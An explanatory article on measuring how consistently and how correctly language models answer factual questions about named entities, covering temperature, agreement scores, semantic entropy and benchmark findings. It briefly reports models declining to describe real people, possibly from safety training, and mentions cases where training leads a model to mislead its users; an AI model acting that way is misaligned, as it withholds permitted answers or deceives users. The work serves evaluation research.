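# Self-consistency and factual correctness in what language models say about entities they know

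## What it means for an answer to be consistent, and for it to be correct

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. People use these models, through assistants such as ChatGPT, to ask about named people, places, organisations and works. They might ask where a scientist was born, who founded a church, or which network first showed a television series. If the same question is repeated ten times, a model may give the same answer each time or several different ones. *Self-consistency*, or consistency, is how far a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. *Correctness* is whether an answer matches the facts, and checking it requires a source outside the model.

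Consistency is agreement among a model's own outputs, and a model can repeat a wrong birthplace as steadily as a right one. Even so, a good deal of software deliberately uses consistency as a proxy for correctness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of error detectors that sample a model repeatedly on the assumption that consistent outputs are more likely to be correct, which is often true. Because consistent outputs can still be wrong, anyone evaluating a model for false statements needs to score consistency and correctness separately.

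### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in small units called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes the cycle that produces each token. The model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats with the longer text as input.

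*Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token at every step, without any randomness. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it maximises the probability of the next token rather than of the whole sequence, so the greedy answer may not be the model's most probable answer overall. *Sampling* draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up in about one draw in five. Much of the variation between repeated answers comes from sampling, because one different token early on changes the input for everything after it.

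A setting called *temperature* controls how much sampled answers vary. The software divides each raw score z by the temperature T before applying softmax, so that token i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Hydari and Iqbal calculate this for four candidates with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their candidates are actions for a customer-service program, but the arithmetic is the same for four cities that could complete "She was born in". The last column below is the cube of the first city's probability.

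| Temperature | City A | City B | City C | City D | Chance that three draws all give A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 26% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 9% |

The raw scores are identical in all three rows. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) states that temperature does not change what the model knows, only how aggressively decoding explores the probabilities already there. But an evaluator who asked the same question three times would call this model fairly steady at one temperature and erratic at another, so a consistency figure is hard to interpret without its temperature. In their review of the field, *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) add that a high temperature may artificially inflate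 inconsistency by making the model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

At the other extreme, the formula is undefined at T = 0, and software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. The model then answers City A every time, whether it gives A 99% of the probability or 30% with three other cities just below it. Identical outputs at temperature zero show that the procedure is deterministic, but we can learn very little from them about how the model spreads its probability.

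In practice, a model can produce different texts from the same prompt even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two groups did not disagree about the birthplace. He traced the differences to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Once this was corrected, all 1,000 texts were identical.

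### Facts, known entities and fabricated details

To decide whether two answers agree, an evaluator must first identify the fact the question asks for. Researchers commonly write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, *born in*, Warsaw). The question supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a test set in this form with 38 relations and 328 ways of phrasing them.

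The form works best where only one object is right. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one country and then the other is correct both times. Elazar and colleagues leave such relations out of their consistency score. They also allow for differences in precision, since giving a person's birthplace as a city and then as the country it lies in is not a contradiction, as giving two different cities would be.

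An *entity* is the named thing that a question is about. A *known entity* is one about which the model has stored information from training. We can't observe this directly, so the label needs a stated test. One option is to use popularity, on the assumption that famous entities appear more often in training text. Another is to look for at least one correct answer. Elazar and colleagues check whether any phrasing of a fact gets the model to produce the right answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, count a fact as known if the right answer appears at least once among greedy and sampled attempts. This second kind of test applies to single facts, so a model may pass on a person's birthplace and fail on the same person's dissertation.

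A *fabricated detail*, a specific false claim that the model states as fact, tends to appear in that gap, often within an otherwise correct answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a plausible machine learning title, a university and a year. All three titles and years were wrong, though ChatGPT's year was off by only one.

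### Four combinations

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which city Marie Curie was born in. The correct answer is Warsaw. The tallies below are made up to show the possible patterns.

| Pattern | Ten answers |
|---|---|
| Consistently right | Warsaw 10 |
| Consistently wrong | Kraków 10 |
| Varying, sometimes right | Warsaw 6, Kraków 3, Paris 1 |
| Varying, never right | Kraków 5, Paris 3, Łódź 2 |

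Gekhman and colleagues give examples from PaLM 2-S, a Google model. When asked who founded Science of Mind, it correctly answered Ernest Holmes on every greedy run. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, it sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. These answers were also greedy, but they differed because the researchers changed the worked examples before the question. When asked where a place called Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the recorded answer. Kalai and colleagues report similar inconsistency in DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

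Without the answer key, a consistently wrong pattern looks exactly like a consistently right one. Tan and colleagues take the model's greedy answer, draw 15 more at temperature 0.5, and label a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* only if all sixteen have the same meaning. If even one differs, they label it an *inconsistent error*. This strict definition groups very different behaviour together, since a model that gives one false city fifteen times and another once is classed with a model that gives sixteen different answers.

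Some classifications do not separate wrong answers that repeat from wrong answers that vary. Gekhman and colleagues label a fact "Unknown" whenever the model never gets it right, so a wrong answer repeated in every sample falls into the same category as the varying states given for Benedict. That may do no harm for their purpose, which was to study what happens when training introduces new facts, but an evaluator looking for false details that repeat would miss them.

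### Three properties that share a name

Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition of consistency in the research they reviewed, and some definitions contradict each other. Three of the properties called consistency matter for factual questions.

One is agreement across repeated samples, as in the Curie example. The evaluator samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as one answer. Deciding whether answers mean the same thing takes some judgement, though. Their software separated answers that dated the launch of BSkyB's digital television service to 1998 from those that said 1 October 1998, and so rated the model uncertain about the date, although the answers did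 not really disagree.

A different test is whether a model's answers agree when the evaluator rewords the question but keeps its meaning. In an example from Elazar and colleagues, a consistent model completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" with the same network, and a model that gives NBC for one and ABC for the other fails. Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, a model could answer NBC to the first wording and ABC to the second on every run, and an evaluator who repeated only one of the prompts would see no inconsistency.

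The remaining property is that a text does not contradict itself. A biography, for example, should not give two birth years. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, study pairs of logically inconsistent sentences that a model generates in the same context. They find these pairs by taking a sentence from a generated description and prompting the model to rewrite it from the same preceding text. ChatGPT first wrote that the computer-vision researcher William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, and on the second request gave 1960. Like repeated sampling, this method has the model answer more than once, so a reader of the original biography would have seen only one of the two dates. By this test, ChatGPT contradicted 17.7% of its sentences in open-ended descriptions.

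When two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both were false. Agreement between sentences doesn't show that they are true, since a biography can be free of contradictions and still get most of its dates wrong.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses "self-consistency" to mean how uniformly a model applies a medical concept across related prompts, which is different from what repeating a question about a birthplace measures. Models with higher self-consistency in this sense were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after controlling for their medical knowledge. This pattern appeared across models but not within any single model.

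### The decoding method called "self-consistency"

In many technical papers, "self-consistency" names a procedure. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for problems that a model solves by writing out intermediate steps. The method samples many lines of reasoning (40 in the main experiments), rather than the single one that greedy decoding produces, and keeps only the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

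The method rests on the hypothesis that a problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty routes go wrong in different ways and are less likely to end at the same answer. This is plausible for arithmetic but much less obviously true of a birthplace, which a model mostly recalls or fails to recall, without different routes to compare. In the made-up Curie tallies, a majority vote would correct the third row, where Warsaw leads with six votes, but would return the wrong answer for the second, where every vote is for Kraków.

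So when a system is said to "use self-consistency", this usually means that it takes a vote among its answers. We can't tell from this how much the answers agree or how often the winning answer is true.

### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

People commonly call false output from a language model *hallucination*. Kalai and colleagues use the word for any plausible falsehood, whether the model repeats it when asked again or gives a different one each time. A hallucination rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

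Farquhar and colleagues use *confabulation* only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term in the same narrow sense.

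This usage is far from universal. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, applies "confabulation" to any false content that a system presents with confidence, and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial word for the same thing. A detector advertised as catching confabulations may therefore cover all false answers or only the ones that vary, depending on its makers' definition. Tan and colleagues avoid "hallucination" because they consider it ambiguous, and write instead of self-consistent or inconsistent errors.

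## Choosing questions about entities the model knows

An evaluator can judge whether a model knows an entity by the entity's popularity, by whether the model answers a question about it correctly, or by whether the model's output claims recognition of the name. These criteria often give different results.

### Popularity

An entity's popularity is easy to look up. Wikipedia publishes page views, which reflect how many readers look for the entity. Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, holds short statements about each entity, such as a person's birthplace or employer, and the number of statements reflects how much people have recorded about it. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), an early test set built around popularity, calls the first kind of measure traffic and the second density.

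An evaluator who describes a set of entities as popular should say by which measure, because different measures can rank the same entities very differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, ranked 35,868 entities by page views and by how often their names appear in a sample of Wikipedia text. The rank correlation was 0.351, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The number of facts in their database that have the entity as the answer correlated with page views at 0.235. The sports broadcaster ESPN was the answer to at least 15 facts but appeared once in the sampled text.

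A bigger limitation is that popularity is a property of the entity, so the model may still lack the particular fact asked for. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of a randomly chosen entity, which had to include three named facts such as occupation, birthplace and children. Software checked whether the overview described the right entity, and only then checked the three facts. Small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), failed the entity check in 54.75% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.91% for large proprietary models. Yet about 40% of the stronger models' answers missed exactly one of the three facts. The software treats an omitted fact like a false one, so some of these misses are omissions rather than fabrications.

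An evaluator can also count how often the subject and the answer appear together, which is a measure more specific to the fact being asked about. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. The number of Wikipedia articles that mention both subject and answer tracked accuracy more closely than the popularity of either one. Very few articles mention both a basketball player and their birthplace, so a player's fame is weak evidence that a model can name it. The median was three such articles for the birthplaces ChatGPT got right and one for those it got wrong.

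### At least one correct answer

Whether a fact passes Gekhman and colleagues' test, at least one correct answer, depends on the number of attempts. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a test requires only one correct answer among the samples, a fact that the model gets right with probability p = 0.05 passes 5% of the time with one sample, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. The test also passes lucky guesses, so it works badly for facts with few possible answers. For example, a model that picks a birth month at random has a 58% chance of naming the right one within ten attempts.

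The test also screens out every self-consistent error, because a fact passes only if at least one of the model's answers is right. To keep such errors in the set, an evaluator can use some facts to check whether the model knows the entity and score the model on others. For example, if the model can give a scientist's field and nationality, the evaluator can treat the scientist as known and then ask about the dissertation.

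In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) solve this differently, by separating storing a fact from recalling it. They extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave the model the text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. They drew eight samples for each task and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. They counted it as known if it passed the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, which in the Oasis example were two asking for the club and two asking in reverse, for the band.

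Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without reasoning first. The storage test uses different prompts from the ordinary questions, so a model can pass it for a given fact and still answer the ordinary question with the same wrong answer every time. This makes the test a better filter for this purpose than "at least one correct answer". However, it requires a source text for every fact, and running the full benchmark on one frontier model costs about $500.

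### The model's own claim to know

An evaluator can also instruct the model to decline when it does not know an entity, but models differ greatly in how readily they do so. Under the same instruction from Robertson and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini declined 49.67% of questions and GPT-4.1 declined 0.33%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right entity in 38.80% of cases. In the remaining cases, Llama declined about half the time, while Gemma almost always described something else. If an evaluator counted an entity as known whenever the model did not decline, Gemma would appear to know far more entities than Llama.

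In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found that models can be wrong both when they indicate that they know a subject and when they indicate that they do not. They asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, or to return an empty list if they did not know it. The subjects included 100 that do not exist, such as "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of these, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. GPT-5.4 also returned empty lists for 32 of 100 real people, at least twice as many as in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that this is a side effect of safety training. Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of 500 real entities at its low reasoning setting and for 15 at its high one, although its stored knowledge was presumably the same.

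Older models had similar problems. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024), ChatGPT correctly named celebrities' parents 57.8% of the time, but correctly named the celebrity when given the parent only 13.2% of the time. It expressed uncertainty on 22.9% of the questions about parents and 56.3% of the questions about celebrities. Its uncertainty rose, as it should have, but far too little for the drop in accuracy. A model's claim not to know is worth recording as an abstention, but it is a poor basis for choosing entities.

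### How the scores move with popularity

Grouping entities by popularity can still be useful for comparing consistency and correctness between groups. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) provide the most direct evidence on agreement in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, where knowledge materialization means turning what a model has stored into an explicit list of facts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a starting entity, such as the Babylonian king Hammurabi, and asked for all the facts it knew about that entity, each written as subject, relation and object. The model then picked out the named entities among the objects, and each became the subject of a new request, until no new entities appeared. They repeated this process ten times at temperature zero for each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies.

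They compared the lists of entities from each pair of runs in two main ways. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of names that appear in both lists, divided by the number of distinct names across the two. *Semantic matching* also accepts differently worded names if software that represents meanings as numbers scores their similarity at 0.95 or higher. In their example, one run returns "Hammurabi", "Marduk Temple" and "Nebuchadnezzar", and another returns "Hammurabi" and "Temple of Marduk". Only one of the four distinct names is in both lists, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.25. With semantic matching, two of the three names in the first list have a match in the second, and both names in the second have a match in the first, so the average is 83.3%.

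For Babylon, the Jaccard similarity averaged 0.33 and the semantic match 58.3%. Scores were somewhat higher for the narrower topics, reaching 0.51 and 69.0% for the DAX 40. Giordano and Razniewski also grouped the entities by popularity, measured by their number of Wikidata statements. Babylonian entities missing from Wikidata had a Jaccard similarity of 0.22 and a semantic match of 48.7%, compared with 0.51 and 72.3% for the most popular quarter of those in Wikidata. The DAX 40 results levelled off among the more popular entities, with 81.1% semantic matches in the second most popular quarter and 78% in the most popular.

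So the runs were more alike for popular entities, but similarity between runs doesn't directly measure whether the model gives the same answer to a repeated question. If a run omits an entity, the model is never asked about anything that entity would have led to, so small differences grow. Two runs can also differ without contradicting each other. One run gave 14 facts about Hammurabi and another gave 40, including all 14. Giordano and Razniewski didn't check whether the facts were true, so we don't know from this study whether the more stable lists for popular entities were also more accurate.

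*Beyond Questions* uses a similar request for everything the model knows, and it does measure correctness. Giordano and Razniewski sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity groups, again using Wikidata statements. A separate language model compares the model's statements with a reference collection, which consists of the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that the collection supports, and *recall* is the share of the reference facts that the model's statements cover.

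| Model | Score | 10–19 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

GPT-5.4's recall rose by 60% from the least to the most popular group, while its precision rose by only 3.5 percentage points. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included instructions to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. At these levels of precision, a list of 10 statements about an obscure entity would contain about 2 unsupported ones, and a list of 50 about a famous entity would contain about 10.

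DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher on both measures for more popular entities, with almost all of the gain between the middle and top groups. Llama 4 Scout's scores hardly changed, and its recall never exceeded 0.081. The effect of popularity therefore varies, so an evaluator can't apply one fixed correction. Two features of the data also affect how to interpret precision. An unsupported statement may be true but missing from the passages the judge saw, which is probably more common for obscure entities. The benchmark also excludes entities with fewer than 10 Wikidata statements, so its least popular group is not especially obscure.

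Popularity can affect correctness even when precision is fairly steady, as GPT-5.4's was, because a model that chooses its own facts can leave out those it doesn't have. It can't do this when someone asks for a dissertation title. When Calderon and colleagues set the questions, popularity made a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The storage rates were much closer, at 99.5% and 94.5%.

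In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for topics rather than entities. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. For 37 of the models, the quality of the references rose with the amount of published work on the topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

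There is some evidence that models may be less consistent about popular entities. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' internal activity across rewordings of the same question and found it less similar when the question was highly popular. Different internal activity can still produce the same answer, so this doesn't show that the answers disagreed, but it is a reason to measure agreement for popular entities rather than assume it.

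It makes sense to sample each popularity group separately and report both scores for each. In *Beyond Questions*, 62% of the entities are in the least popular group and only 5% in the most popular, so a simple random sample would contain few famous entities.

### Writing usable questions

A badly written question can make a model look inconsistent or wrong when it is neither. These made-up examples show three common faults.

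| Draft | Fault | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Robin Williams's child? | Several correct answers | In which city was the actor Robin Williams (1951–2014) born? |
| Who is the chief executive of Siemens? | The answer changes | Who was the chief executive of Siemens on 1 January 2020? |
| Where does Tesla come from? | An inventor or a company | In which village was the inventor Nikola Tesla born? |

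**One correct answer.** Like Elazar and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues left out relations with several right answers, so they kept "capital of" and dropped "has child". They also accepted recognised alternative names for the answer. Calderon and colleagues put each draft question to a language model with web search, and discarded the fact if any of its questions drew several answers or a request for clarification. About 2,200 of the 5,000 candidate facts remained. Calderon and colleagues also rejected facts that a model could easily guess.

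A model can repeat an answer that was correct when its training text was written but is now out of date, and the evaluator will count it as a self-consistent error. This is a particular problem when comparing models with different training cut-offs, which ranged from December 2023 to March 2025 among the models Robertson and colleagues tested. The evaluator can put a date in the question, which should fall before the earliest cut-off, or ask about facts that don't change. In a sample of 100 entities from *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski judged that the facts about 46 of them, such as historical events and people who have died, would never change.

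**An unambiguous name.** Asked repeatedly where Tesla comes from, a model might answer Smiljan, the inventor's birthplace, in some samples and California, for the company, in others. Both answers are true, but an agreement score would count them as a contradiction. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) studied 49 names that can each mean a company or something else, as Apple can mean the company or the fruit. Their six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now several generations old, so the reported rates are out of date, but the experiment still shows how the problem arises.

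In an initial check, every model could describe both meanings of ambiguous names such as "Apple". The models were then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a colour, and were scored on which meaning they chose, not on whether the fact was correct. They chose the right meaning 80.0% of the time, and 90.5% when the question included the type, as in "company Apple". Errors were more common when the question called for the meaning the model did not favour, which tended to be the one with fewer Wikipedia views.

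An ambiguous name can also produce an apparent self-consistent error. Asked for Boeing's date of birth, none of the models took the name to mean the founder, William Boeing. If a model always answers with the year the company began, its answers all agree but none match the answer key, even though the model may know the founder's birthday. Robertson and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a person's years of birth and death to the name, or the entity's type if it is not a person. It is still worth checking which entity an answer describes before scoring it, because Sedova and colleagues' models chose the wrong meaning about one time in ten even with the type included.

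## Measuring whether the model agrees with itself

To measure agreement, an evaluator collects several answers to each question, decides which answers mean the same thing, and computes a score. The evaluator's choices at each step can considerably change the score for the same model.

### Collecting the answers

An evaluator can sample several answers to the same question, or reword the question and take one answer to each version. With repeated sampling, measured agreement depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how much sampled answers vary. In the earlier example of four cities, the chance that two sampled answers name the same city is the sum of the cities' squared probabilities, which is 76% at temperature 0.5, 47% at 1.0 and 32% at 2.0.

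Researchers have not settled on one temperature. Tan and colleagues sample at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at 1.0 to measure agreement, plus one at 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and grade for correctness. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tried several temperatures on trivia questions and found that 0.5 worked best for telling right answers from wrong ones. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. That is a reason to prefer 0.5 for catching errors, but when comparing models, it matters more to use the same temperature throughout and to report it.

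### Pairwise agreement

The simplest score is *pairwise agreement*, the share of all pairs of answers to one question that have the same meaning. Among n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten answers make 45. If n₁ answers have one meaning, n₂ another, and so on, then

pairwise agreement = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Ten identical answers score 1, because all 45 pairs agree. If seven answers name one city and three name another, the seven make 21 agreeing pairs and the three make 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree and the score is 0.53. If six answers are identical and the other four all differ, only the 15 pairs among the six agree, and the score is 0.33.

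The score is usually lower than the share of the most common answer, which is 70% in the second case and 60% in the third. It is also much less strict than requiring every answer to match, as Tan and colleagues do for a self-consistent error. A 9 to 1 split fails that requirement but has a pairwise agreement of 0.80.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Kuhn and colleagues group answers by meaning, because comparing the exact text would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Two answers go into the same group if each logically implies the other, a test called mutual *entailment*. A second, smaller language model takes the question and both answers as input and classifies whether the first answer implies the second, and then the reverse. The question has to be included because the word "Paris" alone implies nothing.

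The software takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches, so it doesn't need to compare every pair. When Kuhn and colleagues checked the test against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage. If it were right 92.7% of the time on all 45 pairs among ten answers, it would misjudge about three.

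If the software wrongly separates one of ten answers that all agree, pairwise agreement falls from 1 to 0.80, so it is worth reading a sample of the groups, particularly for questions where only one answer is separated from the rest.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. In the version that needs only the model's text, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and

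semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. With ten answers, its maximum is ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. The 7 to 3 split gives −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. The table adds two more sets of answers to the three above.

| Ten answers | Pairwise agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 identical | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
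| 7 identical, 3 all different | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 6 identical, 4 all different | 0.33 | 1.23 |

Pairwise agreement and entropy can rank questions differently. Seven identical answers and three that are all different have slightly higher agreement than an even split between two answers, but also higher entropy, because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. Pairwise agreement is the better score for estimating how often two users would get the same answer, and entropy is more useful for spotting a model that produces many different answers.

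If a provider releases the model's output probabilities, software can use these instead of counts. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two approaches performed about equally well.

High entropy is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question, the model gave an average of 1.89 distinct answers to questions it got right and 3.89 to those it got wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored it by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording alone.

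Farquhar and colleagues say the method is not meant to catch errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or cases where training has led a model to mislead its users. In all of these, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the entropy is then zero. Their AUROC figures still count these answers as errors, so they regard the figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects the errors it was designed for. But detectors of this kind do badly on repeated errors, which matters to an evaluator interested in all false answers.

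### ParaRel and agreement across rewordings

Systematic measurement of factual consistency began with ParaRel. Elazar and colleagues built its 328 wordings by taking one per relation from an existing test and adding others from an earlier collection, Wikipedia sentences and their own annotators. To check the new wordings, they asked graduate students whether a sample meant the same as the originals, and the students agreed in 95.5% of cases.

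The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, early language models that fill in a missing word. For each wording, they took the model's top choice from a list of possible answers, such as cities. They then calculated how often pairs of wordings got the same answer, using the 31 relations with only one right answer. The table compares BERT-large with a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation.

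| Measure | BERT-large | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Pairs of wordings that agree | 61.1% | 100% |
| Right on every wording | 29.5% | 23.1% |

The baseline is perfectly consistent because its answer doesn't depend on the subject of the question, and it is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Agreement also varied widely between relations; for BERT-large, it was 92% for capitals and 44% for owners.

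Elazar and colleagues report consistency separately for facts the model gets right under at least one wording and facts it never gets right. For BERT-large, 65.2% of pairs of wordings agreed in the first group and 48.1% in the second. Every answer in the second group is wrong, so nearly half of its pairs agreed on a false answer. For example, BERT-large named Microsoft as the creator of Yahoo! Messenger under all three wordings shown in the paper.

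The 17-point gap probably understates the difference between facts the model has learned and facts it hasn't. A model that gives many different answers is more likely to give the right one by chance, and one correct answer puts the fact in the first group, where its varied answers lower the average consistency.

These models are far behind current ones. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), newer models answered each multiple-choice question in its original wording and five rewordings. On average, they chose the same option all six times for about 70–85% of questions. This is not directly comparable with ParaRel's 61.1%, because ParaRel counts agreement between pairs of wordings rather than across all of them, and the newer models had only four options.

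If an evaluator samples the answers, some disagreement between wordings will be random. Suppose a model is asked ten times where Seinfeld "originally aired" and ten times where it "premiered", and answers NBC seven times and ABC three times for each wording. Of the 100 pairs that take one answer from each wording, 58 agree, a rate of 0.58. Pairs of answers to the same wording agree no more often, at a rate of 0.53, so there is no evidence that the wording matters. If the model instead answered NBC all ten times for the first wording and ABC all ten times for the second, agreement would be 1 within each wording and 0 between them.

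*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as graders, makes this comparison with repeated prompts. It also shows that formatting can distort the result. In one comparison involving Anthropic's Sonnet, the software could not interpret 32.7% of replies to one wording and 12.2% of replies to the other, and these unreadable replies caused much of the apparent disagreement.

### Checking a biography sentence by sentence

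A biography contains many claims, so two versions can agree on some and differ on others. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a method that scores each sentence separately. The model writes one biography at temperature 0 and then 20 more at temperature 1. In the most accurate variant, a language model compares each sentence of the first biography with each of the 20 samples and outputs "yes" if the sample supports the sentence or "no" if it doesn't. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other output as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 15 samples support and five do not scores 0.25.

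Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found only 27.0% accurate. The method scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding false sentences, on a measure that combines the share of false sentences it finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Random guessing would score 73.0, since most of the sentences were false. The method scored 67.1 at finding accurate sentences, compared with 27.0 for guessing.

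A much cheaper variant looks for the word in each sentence that is rarest across the samples, and scored 85.6 for false sentences. Using fewer samples also saves money, with little loss of accuracy. The method's scores for whole passages had a correlation with human ratings of 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four.

The method has several weaknesses as a measure of consistency. A sample that omits a fact doesn't support it, so a true but minor detail can look suspect because most of the sampled biographies leave it out. A sentence can also contain both true and false information, as Manakul and colleagues point out, and a single score can't separate them. If the same invented dissertation title appears in all 20 samples, a sentence stating that title scores 0, the same as a well-established fact.

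Farquhar and colleagues address the first two problems in their own test on biographies. They had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the text into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answers each question three times, and the software computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions. Direct questions prevent the model from leaving the fact out, but a question that misses the point of the claim gives a misleading score. Farquhar and colleagues found that the question-writing step caused most of the procedure's errors.

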